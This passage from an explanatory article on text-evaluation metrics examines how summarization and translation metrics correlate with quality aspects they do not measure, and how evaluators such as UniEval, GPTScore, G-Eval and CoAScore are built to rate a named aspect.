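which is 0.50 if the aspects are unrelated and 0.79 if $\rho$ is 0.5. Even a flawless overall judge would therefore fall well short of 1. AUTO-J's average of 0.198 is poor by any of these standards. But the gap between TIGERScore at 0.384 and Themis at 0.553 could mean that TIGERScore is a worse judge of summaries, or only that it can't be told which aspect to rate, and the averages don't separate the two.

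## Why can a metric correlate with a quality it does not measure?

ROUGE-1 gives a summary the same score whatever order its sentences come in. This follows from the formula, which Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, write as a sum over the different words $w$:

$$M = \sum_{w} \min\big(c_R(w),\ c_S(w)\big)$$

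Here $c_S(w)$ and $c_R(w)$ are the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the summary and in the reference. Precision and recall divide $M$ by the lengths of the two texts, so shuffling the sentences doesn't change either score. "The guard slipped. He dropped his rifle." and "He dropped his rifle. The guard slipped." get identical scores against any reference, although a reader of the second version can't tell who "he" is.

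ROUGE-1 ignores sentence order, yet it has a tau of 0.25 with the experts' coherence ratings in SummEval, where a random ranking would average 0. Word counts may carry some information about coherence, since a summary that keeps repeating itself is hard to follow. But much of the correlation probably comes from a confounding aspect, which is another quality that ROUGE-1 does track and that rises and falls with coherence across these systems.

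### How two correlations produce a third

Suppose that a metric's scores correlate with human relevance ratings at $a = 0.7$, and that the relevance ratings correlate with the fluency ratings at $b = 0.8$, both by Pearson's coefficient. These two numbers already limit what the metric's correlation with fluency can be. To see why, rescale all three sets of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then split the metric's scores $m$ and the fluency ratings $f$ into a part that follows the relevance ratings $r$ and a remainder:

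$$m = a\,r + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;u, \qquad f = b\,r + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;v$$

The remainders $u$ and $v$ have variance 1 and no correlation with $r$. If we multiply the two expressions and average over all the texts, the terms that mix $r$ with a remainder vanish, which leaves

$$\text{corr}(m, f) = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\text{corr}(u, v).$$

The last correlation lies between −1 and 1, so the metric's correlation with fluency must lie within $ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$. For 0.7 and 0.8, this range is 0.56 ± 0.43, or about 0.13 to 0.99. Even if the metric's remainder is uncorrelated with fluency, the metric correlates with fluency at 0.56.

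The correlation must be positive whenever $a^2 + b^2$ is greater than 1. *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out the case where $a$ and $b$ are equal, in which both must exceed about 0.71. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains the geometry. If we picture each set of scores as an arrow, the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Correlations of 0.7 and 0.8 correspond to angles of 45.6° and 36.9°. The angle between the metric and fluency can't be larger than the sum of these angles, 82.4°, which is less than the 90° needed for a correlation of zero.

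The term $\text{corr}(u, v)$ is the partial correlation between the metric and fluency with relevance held fixed. Solving the equation for it gives

$$\text{corr}(u, v) = \frac{\text{corr}(m, f) - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}.$$

With the same $a$ and $b$, three possible results for the metric would mean very different things:

| Correlation with fluency | Partial correlation, relevance held fixed |
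|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | −0.37 |

Among texts of equal relevance, this metric would tend to give the less fluent ones higher scores, even though its reported correlation of 0.40 with fluency would make it seem a modest fluency metric. The calculation assumes linear relationships and accurate relevance ratings. If the ratings contain a lot of error, holding them fixed doesn't fully hold relevance fixed.

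Counting pairs gives a similar bound for Kendall's tau, the measure in the SummEval table. ROUGE-1 and the relevance ratings order 40 of the 136 pairs of systems differently. *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) reports a tau of 0.69 between the relevance and coherence ratings, which means that they order 21 pairs differently. ROUGE-1 and coherence can differ only on pairs where relevance differs from one of them, so on at most 61 pairs. They must order the other 75 or more the same way, so we know without comparing them directly that their tau is at least (75 − 61)/136, or 0.10.

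### Damaging one aspect at a time

The bound shows that a metric can correlate with a quality it does not measure, but not that this actually happened. Ernst and colleagues checked with a perturbation test, in which researchers deliberately damage one aspect of a text and see which scores fall. (Other researchers have since used such tests on LLM judges.) For each of the three aspects other than relevance, they took the SummEval metric that had the highest system-level correlation with that aspect, choosing only from metrics designed to measure relevance. They then damaged that aspect in the summaries of one system at a time.

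| Aspect | Damage | Best metric and its tau | Systems that lost rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Sentences in random order | chrF, 0.40 | 0 of 17 |
| Consistency | Every person's name replaced by that of another person in the article | ROUGE-3, 0.71 | 2 of 17 |
| Fluency | Every verb reduced to its dictionary form | METEOR, 0.61 | 0 of 17 |

One of the summaries says that the football pundit Paul Merson "has restarted his row with Andros Townsend", a midfielder. The version with damaged consistency says that the manager Roy Hodgson has restarted the row. The version with damaged fluency says that Merson "have restart his row" and that Townsend "be bring on with only seven minutes remain". The version with shuffled sentences opens with "The Tottenham midfielder" before naming Townsend.

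Ernst and colleagues counted a system as losing rank only if it fell below a system that the metric had originally scored significantly lower, so the metrics' scores may have dropped somewhat without a loss of rank. The test shows that ruining an aspect throughout a system's output lowered its score by less than the usual gap between two clearly different systems.

The results are unsurprising given how these metrics work. chrF counts character sequences, and shuffling whole sentences changes only the few that span two sentences. METEOR, as Fabbri and colleagues describe it, also matches words that share a stem, so "restart" still counts as a match for "restarted". ROUGE-3 counts three-word sequences, and changing a name breaks the ones that contain it, but names are a small part of most summaries.

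The test relies on the assumption that people would have ranked the damaged systems lower. To check it, Ernst and colleagues took, for each aspect, three damaged systems that the metric had failed to rank lower. They paired each with an undamaged system that was at least six places below it in the metric's ranking and that SummEval's human raters had also ranked lower. For 20 articles per pair, annotators chose the summary that was better on that aspect. One of the researchers judged coherence. For the other two aspects, three crowd workers judged each comparison, and the majority decided.

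For fluency, the annotators preferred the undamaged system in all 60 comparisons. For coherence they preferred it in 44 of 60, with a clear or fairly clear win in each pair (65%, 80% and 75%). For consistency they preferred it in 60%, 50% and 75% of comparisons. Ernst and colleagues conclude that all nine damaged systems should have lost rank, but with 20 comparisons per pair, one of the consistency results is a tie and another is 12 to 8, which could easily be chance. There is therefore strong evidence against METEOR as a measure of fluency, but weaker evidence against ROUGE-3 as a measure of consistency. The lower-ranked systems may have made factual errors too, which would make a wrong name in a damaged system's text less decisive.

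### Holding relevance fixed

Ernst and colleagues suspected that relevance was the confounding aspect, since the metrics were designed to measure it. They first calculated how strongly the human ratings of the four aspects correlate with one another, by Kendall's tau:

| Aspects | System averages | Single summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and relevance | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Fluency and relevance | 0.61 | 0.21 |
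| Consistency and fluency | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Consistency and relevance | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Coherence and consistency | 0.28 | 0.24 |

All six correlations are positive, and all are higher for system averages. Ernst and colleagues attribute this to developers trying to improve everything at once, so a better system tends to be better on every aspect.

To control for relevance, they sorted the 1,700 summaries into five buckets by average relevance rating, rounded to the nearest whole number. Relevance varies little within a bucket, so it can't explain much of the correlation there between a metric's scores and fluency. They calculated this correlation in each bucket, averaged the results with more weight on larger buckets, and compared the average with the original correlation. They used individual summaries because 17 system averages would have been too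 few to divide into buckets.

They repeated this with each aspect held fixed in turn. The table gives the median change across the metrics designed for relevance, as a share of the original correlation:

| Correlation with | Coherence fixed | Consistency fixed | Fluency fixed | Relevance fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | – | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Fluency | 0.50 | 0.62 | – | 0.72 |
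| Relevance | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 | – |

The 0.82 means that a typical metric's correlation with coherence changed by 82%, nearly always downwards, so a correlation of 0.20 would shrink to about 0.04. But the metrics' correlations with relevance barely changed when another aspect was held fixed. When relevance was held fixed, ROUGE-1's correlation changed by 99% for coherence, 67% for consistency and 90% for fluency. Its correlation with coherence fell almost to zero, as we would expect of a metric that isn't affected by the order of sentences.

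Partial correlation gave similar results for coherence (0.87) and fluency (0.63), but only 0.42 for consistency, so the estimate of how much of a metric's correlation with consistency is due to relevance depends on the method. The changes in the fluency row also aren't specific to relevance, because fixing consistency changed those correlations nearly as much.

The confounding aspect depends on the kind of metric. Ernst and colleagues ran the same analysis on statistics that count repeated phrases, a rough sign of poor coherence. Fixing coherence changed these statistics' correlations with the other three aspects by 73% to 79%, while fixing relevance changed their correlation with coherence by only 14%. A third group counts phrases that don't occur in the article. For these, consistency and fluency both appeared to be confounding aspects, but Ernst and colleagues suspect that the real cause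 is how freely a summary rewords its source, which SummEval doesn't rate.

The results for repeated phrases also suggest that reduced variation in coherence is not the main reason correlations fall within relevance buckets. Summaries in the same bucket differ less in coherence, which would lower the correlation even for a metric that does measure coherence. But if this were the main cause, the statistics on repeated phrases should have lost far more than 14% of their correlation with coherence.

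Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only SummEval, because no other large collection allowed the same analysis, and that something other than relevance could explain the correlations between the human ratings. They also note that they rely partly on reasoning about what a metric could measure, and that they give no threshold above which a change proves a correlation spurious. The relevance buckets are also coarse. Within them, coherence and relevance ratings still correlate at 0.27, about half the original 0.53, so relevance may still account for some of a metric's remaining correlation with coherence.

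Later work on summarization fits this account. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) accepts the finding and recommends ruling out confounding factors before crediting a metric with measuring an aspect. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) introduces a metric designed to measure relevance and reports summary-level Pearson correlations on SummEval of 0.24 with relevance, 0.20 with coherence, 0.03 with consistency and 0.01 with fluency. The metric correlates almost as strongly with coherence as with relevance, and coherence ratings follow relevance ratings more closely than ratings of the other aspects do.

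Even the correlation with relevance may exist largely because summaries with the right content also tend to use the right nouns. Deutsch and Roth used summaries in which expert annotators had marked every phrase that expressed the same information as a phrase in the reference. On average, only 25% of ROUGE-1's matches, and 15% of BERTScore's by weight, were between phrases with the same information. Most of the rest were shared topic words, or common words such as "the". A summary can share its topic with the reference and still get the story wrong. Holding the other three aspects fixed wouldn't reveal whether shared topic words explain the correlation, since none of those aspects is a rating of topic.

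### A narrow range and a few weak systems

Relevance can't fully explain the system-level correlations in SummEval. ROUGE-1 has a tau of 0.41 with relevance, but 0.53 with consistency and 0.52 with fluency. If ROUGE-1 correlated with fluency only because both correlate with relevance, its tau with fluency should be below 0.41. It would be roughly 0.41 times the 0.61 correlation between relevance and fluency, or 0.25. Ernst and colleagues argue that a confounding aspect found in single summaries must also be present in the system averages. That may be true, but the averages could also contain other confounding aspects, some of them stronger.

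Another possible cause is that a few systems with unusually low ratings can largely determine a correlation. Of the 17 average consistency ratings that Fabbri and colleagues report, 14 lie between 4.65 and 4.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. The other three belong to Bottom-Up (4.25), GPT-2 (3.40) and Improve-abs (3.27). These three systems account for about 82% of the variance in the consistency averages, so a Pearson correlation with consistency would depend mostly on the scores a metric gave them.

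Tau gives every pair the same weight, which causes a different problem. The 14 closely rated systems make up 91 of the 136 pairs, so two-thirds of the result depends on differences of at most 0.34 points, and often much less. For example, BanditSum averages 4.99 and LEAD-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences, averages 4.98. Each average comes from 300 ratings, so this lead amounts to about three rating points in total.

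The same three systems also have the lowest average ratings for fluency and for relevance. A detector that could only identify these three as bad, and ordered all other pairs at random, would get 42 pairs right, plus half of the others on average. Its average tau would be 42/136, or 0.31, for consistency, fluency and relevance. For coherence it would average only 0.18, because the experts rated GPT-2's summaries fairly coherent. A table of these results would seem to show a metric that partly measures the first three aspects and measures coherence less well. Fabbri and colleagues found a similar weakness in coherence for most real metrics.

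Real metrics don't work exactly like this detector. On the full test set, Bottom-Up has a higher ROUGE-1 score (0.412) than LEAD-3 (0.399). Copying probably also affects correlations with consistency, since a summary made of long passages from the article seldom contradicts it. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested this in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, using FactCC and DAE, two models that other researchers had trained to check whether an article supports its summary. They compared both models with density, a simple measure of how long the copied passages are.

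In single SummEval summaries, FactCC's scores correlated with the human consistency ratings at 0.36 and with density at 0.59. For DAE the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. Durmus and colleagues then checked how often each measure put two systems in the same order as the human raters. They did this for all pairs, and again for a group of systems that were rated above 4.5 for consistency and copied relatively little:

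| Measure | All pairs of systems | Consistent systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Model trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

In the second column, copying no longer separates the systems, and both trained models do worse than chance. The last row shows the remedy that Durmus and colleagues tried. Their model predicts consistency and density from the same internal representation, but they reversed the learning signal for density during training so that the representation would lose the information that predicts density. This model did best in both columns, though 59% is still low for choosing between two good systems. The experiment shows that a confounder can affect a metric built for the aspect being measured as well as one built for something else.

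Translation researchers had found the same drop among similar systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes results from the yearly competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Leading metrics correlated with human judgments at up to 0.9 across all systems, but some of the correlations turned negative when only the four best systems were compared. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) found that agreement among summarization metrics depended on how wide the range of scores was, rather than on whether the scores were high or low.

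A test for confounding therefore has to control for the range of ratings. Li and Chaturvedi (2026) designed such a test for LLM judges in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*. To test a judge's consistency scores, they divide the summaries at each level of the human consistency rating equally between two sets. One set holds the summaries whose other ratings are close to their consistency rating, and the other holds those whose other ratings diverge from it. Both sets therefore have the same spread of consistency ratings. They then compare the judge's correlation with the human ratings in the two sets. If the judge rates only consistency, the two correlations should be about equal.

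Li and Chaturvedi tried the test on FactScore, which breaks a summary into single facts and calculates the share that the article supports, so style has little chance to affect the score. With three different language models as checkers, the gap in correlation between the halves was 5.0 to 5.9 points and not statistically significant. For an ordinary judge that writes an analysis and then gives a rating, the gap was 12.0 to 22.4 points and significant each time. Without the control for spread, the test wrongly flagged FactScore with two of the three models.

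### Scoring translations and replies without reading the evidence

Ernst and colleagues relied on an argument about what the metrics could measure. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, avoided the need for such an argument by building "sentinel metrics" that lack the required information. One takes only the translation as input, without the source text, so it can't check whether the meaning is right. A second takes only the source sentence, and a third only the reference translation, so neither is given the text it scores. All three are language models they trained to predict human quality scores from earlier WMT competitions.

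They then recomputed the rankings of the metrics submitted to the 2023 competition, with the sentinels included. In the overall ranking for single segments (sentences or short paragraphs), the sentinel that reads only the translation had an average correlation of 0.626, just above COMET's 0.622. The next table shows places in the Chinese-to-English ranking by Pearson correlation. Metrics without a statistically significant difference share a place.

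| Metric | All translations pooled | Translations of the same segment compared |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 2 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 3 | 11 |
| Sentinel, source only | 4 | 14 |
| Sentinel, reference only | 5 | 14 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |

The sentinel that reads only the source can do well in the first column because some sentences are harder to translate than others. If it learns to recognize the harder ones, it can predict that their translations will be worse, which produces a good correlation in pooled data. When Perrella and colleagues compared only translations of the same segment and averaged the results, this sentinel fell to last place because it gives all translations of a segment the same score. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 and wasn't trained on human scores, rose from seventh place to first.

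The best metrics may resemble the sentinels in some ways. XCOMET-Ensemble's pooled scores had a correlation of 0.75 with those of the sentinel that uses only the source text, and 0.65 with the human scores. The metric almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although the human raters had found many of these perfect or nearly so. Perrella and colleagues point out that the models were trained in similar ways on similar data, which probably explains part of the resemblance. WMT included the sentinels in its 2024 competition, and *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compares their ranks under four measures of agreement. The source-only sentinel ranked 25th under three and 13th under the fourth, so some ways of measuring agreement still give it an advantage.

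This is relevant to the bucketing results because Ernst and colleagues also pooled all 1,700 summaries. Sorting the summaries by relevance only partly removes the advantage of recognizing easy articles. Repeating the analysis within each article would show how much this advantage matters.

There is a simpler version of the sentinel test for replies in a conversation. Durmus and colleagues scored replies by length and by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the wording a lower probability. Both measures ignore the rest of the conversation, so neither can detect whether a reply answers what the other person said. On Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about set topics, a simple combination of the two correlated with human quality ratings significantly better than all three trained metrics they tested. On two other collections, the best simple measure did about as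 well as the best trained metric.

### The objection that prediction is enough

If a metric's ranking agrees with the coherence ratings often enough, it is useful for predicting coherence, whatever it measures, as long as the new systems resemble those in the test. When good systems are better at everything and the gaps between them are large, a measure of one aspect also predicts the others.

The prediction fails when one aspect changes without the rest. Suppose a team adds a step that puts the sentences of each summary into a better order. Coherence improves, but the other aspects and the ROUGE-1 score stay the same. A correlation of 0.25, or even 0.9, across 17 older systems would not help the team detect this improvement. Developers often make such changes because they tend to work on one weakness at a time. Small changes are also a problem, since Deutsch and colleagues found a near-zero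 correlation for ROUGE-1 among closely matched systems.

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, measured how often two aspects of translation quality rank systems differently and how metrics behave when they do. They used WMT data in which experts had marked individual errors, and sorted the errors into adequacy (the meaning is wrong) and fluency (the language is wrong). In five test sets from 2023 and 2024, adequacy and fluency ranked between 26% and 33% of system pairs in opposite orders. A single score can match only one of the two orders for such a pair.

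| Metric | Correct when the aspects agree | Sides with adequacy when they conflict | Sides with fluency when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 92% | 78% | 22% |
| MetricX-24 | 94% | 64% | 36% |
| BLEU | 74% | 71% | 29% |
| FluencyX | 84% | 22% | 78% |

CometKiwi XXL is a large relative of COMET that works without a reference. FluencyX, which Shayegh and colleagues trained only on fluency errors, takes only the translation as input. If we combine the columns, CometKiwi XXL orders roughly 72% of all pairs correctly by fluency (a tau of about 0.44), and FluencyX roughly 82%. Nearly all of CometKiwi XXL's correct orderings come from pairs where adequacy gives the same order, so its 72% overstates how well it measures fluency. Where the two orders differ, it ranks the less fluent system higher almost four times out of five.

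The choice of systems also affects which aspect a single score seems to measure. In these test sets, the variance of the systems' adequacy scores was on average three times that of their fluency scores (0.36 against 0.12). The experts' own total, which adds both kinds of error, therefore agreed with the adequacy ranking in 86% of the cases where the two aspects conflicted. Shayegh and colleagues then built artificial systems that balanced the two aspects more evenly. CometKiwi XXL, which had been the best of 13 metrics at ordering pairs of real systems by the experts' total, came seventh on the balanced set.

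Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that artificial systems are unrepresentative, and control the balance by giving the real ones different weights. They describe the balance as adequacy's share of the two variances:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adequacy}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{adequacy}} + \sigma^2_{\text{fluency}}}$$

The average variances above give a $\beta$ of 0.75. It is 0.88 for the 2023 Chinese–English set, with variances of 0.23 and 0.03, and 0.69 for the 2024 English–German set, with variances of 0.24 and 0.11. A user chooses a value, and the method of Shayegh and Kazemi finds the most nearly equal weights that produce it. The user can then test a metric at several values and see whether its good result depends on one particular mix of systems. No weighting can produce a balance more extreme than that of the most extreme pair of systems in the set.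 If no two systems differ mainly in fluency, the data can't show how a metric would handle such a difference.

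## How are evaluators built to rate a named aspect?

An evaluator can rate separate aspects only if it has a separate output for each one or accepts the aspect as an input. COMES has four outputs trained on human ratings, so adding a fifth aspect would require more ratings and retraining. Most other designs accept the aspect in words, as a question, an instruction or a checklist item. They return a number for anything a user types in, but that number may not measure the aspect. Depending on the design, the number is tied to the aspect by training examples, a definition in the prompt, or only the aspect's name.

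### Turning an aspect into a yes-or-no question

UniEval, which Zhong and colleagues built in 2022, converts each aspect into a question. For coherence it is "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" A language model called T5 receives the question $q$ together with the text to rate $x$, its source $c$ and, for some aspects, a reference $y$. The score depends only on how probable the model finds two possible answers:

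$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c, q)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c, q) + P(\text{No} \mid x, y, c, q)}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. For fluency and consistency, UniEval scores each sentence and averages the results.

Zhong and colleagues couldn't afford enough human ratings to train on, so they made their own examples. Reference summaries served as the good ones, and a rule for each aspect turned good summaries into bad ones:

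| Aspect | How a good summary becomes a bad one |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Replace one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary |
| Consistency | Swap a word for its opposite, change a number or a name, or cut part of a sentence |
| Fluency | Repeat, delete or shuffle a stretch of words |
| Relevance | Replace several sentences |

Each aspect had 30,000 examples, half of them good. These examples tie UniEval's score to the aspect, but they define it more narrowly than the question does. For coherence, T5 learns to detect a sentence that came from another summary. None of the coherence examples has its own sentences in the wrong order, although Ernst and colleagues tested coherence by putting sentences in the wrong order. A sentence from another summary will usually make a claim that the article doesn't support, so many of the incoherent examples are also inconsistent.

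The good examples may have faults, since many CNN/DailyMail references are poorly organized. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge noise in the bad examples, because deleting an unimportant phrase can leave a sentence fluent.

Before this stage, they trained T5 on about 185,000 yes-or-no questions from other tasks. Some asked whether one text follows from another, and leaving these out lowered the Spearman correlation with human ratings of consistency from 0.472 to 0.417. Others asked whether a sentence opened a particular news story, and leaving those out lowered the correlation with ratings of coherence from 0.546 to 0.498.

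The order of training also mattered. After training on all four aspects at once, the model's coherence scores had a correlation of 0.495 with the coherence ratings of single SummEval summaries. Zhong and colleagues then trained on coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance in turn, each time mixing in a few examples from the earlier aspects so that the model would retain what it had learned. This raised the correlation for coherence to 0.575 and changed the correlations for the other three aspects by 0.03 or less.

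Here are the full results for the four versions of UniEval trained on one aspect each, with the version trained on all four for comparison:

| Trained on | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence only | 0.546 | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| Consistency only | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| Fluency only | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Relevance only | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.463 |
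| All four in turn | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |

Each of the four single-aspect models is the best of the four on its own aspect, so the artificial examples have an effect. But the relevance model rates coherence almost as well as the coherence model does (0.543 against 0.546), largely because the rules used to create their examples differ only in how many sentences they replace. The consistency model, whose examples come from a very different rule, reaches only 0.176 on coherence.

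The human ratings probably contribute as well, since coherence and relevance are the two aspects whose ratings correlate most strongly in SummEval. CTC, an earlier evaluator that aligns the information in two texts, shows a similar overlap without using these rules. Its relevance version correlates at 0.428 with human ratings of relevance and 0.402 with those of coherence.

A user can also ask UniEval about an aspect it has no training examples for. Zhong and colleagues specified a new aspect with a single word, asking whether replies in a conversation were "understandable". The scores correlated with human ratings of understandability at 0.468, compared with 0.327 for the best variant of USR. This result could still come largely from what the model had learned about naturalness and coherence. A stricter test would check whether asking about understandability predicts these ratings better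 than asking about naturalness.

### The probability of a text under an instruction

GPTScore (2023) needs no training examples. Like BARTScore, it measures how probable a language model finds a finished text, but Fu and colleagues put an instruction in front:

$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t},\ T(d, a, S))$$

The template $T$ combines the task description $d$, the aspect $a$ and the source $S$ into one prompt. For fluency, the instruction is "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text". The instruction only changes the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens $h_t$ of an existing summary, and the model doesn't write a new one. To rate another aspect, the user changes the instruction.

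The summary and the article are the same for every aspect, so only the wording of the instruction can make the scores for two aspects differ. Suppose that two summaries score −1.5 and −1.9 without an instruction, and that asking for fluency raises these scores by 0.10 and 0.12. The first summary still scores higher. The order would reverse only if the instruction raised the second score by over 0.4 more than it raised the first.

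Fu and colleagues compared scores with and without an instruction in SummEval. These are average Spearman correlations over the models they tested:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.380 | 0.404 | 0.358 | 0.313 |
| Instruction naming the aspect | 0.402 | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.322 |

The gains for individual models are small, though many were statistically significant. A score computed without an instruction can't depend on the aspect, yet in every column its correlation is about 95% or more of the correlation with an instruction. The instruction also describes the task, so naming the aspect may account for only part of the difference. On this evidence, GPTScore measures the general probability of a summary, with a slight adjustment for the aspect.

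A second experiment used human ratings of how interesting the replies in a conversation were. With the question "Is this response interesting to the conversation?", a mid-sized GPT-3 model's scores had a correlation of 0.308 with those ratings. Adding "specific" and "engaging" to the question raised the correlation to 0.486, and with five aspects in the question it was 0.514. Fu and colleagues conclude that adding the definitions of related aspects improves evaluation. The added aspects do improve prediction of these ratings, but the score then measures something broader than whether the reply is interesting. Fu and colleagues also ordered the added aspects by how strongly their human ratings correlated with the ratings of interest, and a user with a new aspect wouldn't have those ratings.

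The method's results depended heavily on the model. On ratings of whole conversations, the GPT-3 version text-davinci-001 had an average correlation of 0.543, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, reached only 0.135. In 2023 GPT-4 didn't give users token probabilities, so researchers who wanted to use it had to ask for a rating instead.

### A definition, a form and a weighted rating

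Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, asked for the rating directly. Their prompt for the coherence of a summary has five parts:

1. A description of the task, which is to rate a summary on one aspect.
2. A definition of coherence, close to SummEval's, with a scale from 1 to 5.
3. A list of evaluation steps, which the model wrote beforehand from the first two parts.
4. The article and the summary.
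5. A form that ends with "Coherence:", where the model fills in a number.

Language models nearly always answer with a whole number, often the same one for many texts, which produces ties. G-Eval therefore uses the probability $p(s_i)$ of each possible rating $s_i$ and takes the weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Since GPT-4 didn't provide the probabilities, Liu and colleagues had it answer 20 times and used the frequencies instead. Seven 2s, eleven 3s and two 4s would give a score of (14 + 33 + 8)/20, or 2.75.

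In this design the prompt's definition ties the number to the aspect, and Liu and colleagues measured how much that definition contributes. They removed parts of the prompt and recomputed the Spearman correlations for single SummEval summaries:

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |
| Without the evaluation steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 |
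| Only the aspect's name and the scale | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 |

Given only the aspect's name, GPT-4 reaches 83% to 88% of the full correlation. It may have learned what "fluency" and "coherence" mean from its training data, or it may rate general quality regardless of the name. These correlations don't show which, so researchers have had to test separately whether LLM judges confuse aspects.

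The evaluation steps can also lead a judge to rate something other than the defined aspect. The definition of coherence concerns how a summary builds from sentence to sentence, but the model's second step is to check whether the summary "covers the main topic and key points of the news article", which SummEval calls relevance. A judge that follows this step will give a well-organized summary a lower coherence rating if it leaves out an important fact. When a model writes the steps, it is worth reading them before relying on the scores.

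G-Eval's results are dated because GPT-4 is several generations old, but the procedure is still in use. *RubriX* (2026) describes DeepEval, a toolkit for testing language models, as offering G-Eval for user-written criteria. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same weighted sum on a scale from 0 to 100. In its example, a judge that gives a 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40 produces a score of 34. One of the paper's two scores is for "coherency", which it defines as being clear, relevant and well structured, so a low score could mean that a reply is badly organized or off topic.

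### Showing the model rated examples

A prompt can also contain examples of texts with their ratings. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*, showed a GPT-3 model four summaries, each followed by the aspect's name and a human rating between 0 and 1. The prompt ended with a fifth summary and the aspect's name, and the model supplied the rating. The prompt did not define the aspect, so the model could infer what to measure only from the aspect's name and the four rated summaries.

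Jain and colleagues also varied the other input by aspect. For fluency and coherence, the prompt contained only the summaries. For consistency it also contained the articles, and for relevance it contained reference summaries. A fluency score from this evaluator can't reflect whether the summary agrees with the article, because the article isn't in the prompt. G-Eval's coherence prompt does include the article, so its coherence score could reflect that agreement.

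They reserved 64 rated SummEval summaries as possible examples, tested on the other 1,536, and tried two ways of choosing the four:

| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples at random | 0.476 | 0.486 | 0.366 | 0.467 |
| One from each quarter of the scale | 0.497 | 0.298 | 0.397 | 0.485 |
| UniEval | 0.591 | 0.433 | 0.445 | 0.473 |

Spreading the examples over the rating scale sharply reduced the correlation with consistency ratings. Most SummEval summaries have near-perfect consistency ratings, so random examples usually had high ratings, while the spread-out ones made low ratings look common. The examples therefore convey how often each rating occurs in the dataset as well as what the aspect means. Evaluating summaries with a different mix of errors could require different examples.

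In a further test, three people rated summaries by GPT-3 and two other systems, BRIO and T0. Both the people and the evaluator ranked GPT-3 first, BRIO second and T0 last on all four aspects, while ROUGE-L and BARTScore ranked GPT-3 last. The evaluator clearly improved on the older metrics here, but the result doesn't show that it rates aspects separately, because a single overall score with the same order would have matched the human rankings equally well.

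### Rating related aspects first

Gong and Mao (2023) argue in *CoAScore* that evaluators lose information when they rate each aspect in isolation. Their method prompts ChatGPT three times. ChatGPT first lists and defines aspects related to the one being rated. For the coherence of a summary, it listed logical flow, consistency of tone and style, relevance, cohesive devices (such as linking words) and conciseness. It then rates the text on all of these. Finally, it rates coherence itself, with the related definitions and ratings in the prompt.

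They compared this with asking ChatGPT for the target rating alone. These are Spearman correlations over all SummEval summaries pooled together:

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target aspect alone | 0.440 | 0.366 | 0.362 | 0.277 |
| With 5 related aspects | 0.499 | 0.354 | 0.379 | 0.420 |
| With 10 related aspects | 0.541 | 0.339 | 0.367 | 0.478 |
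| With 20 related aspects | 0.460 | 0.340 | 0.308 | 0.439 |

Relevance gained the most and coherence also improved, while consistency declined slightly. Judging consistency depends on comparing individual statements with the article, and ratings of other qualities may not help with that.

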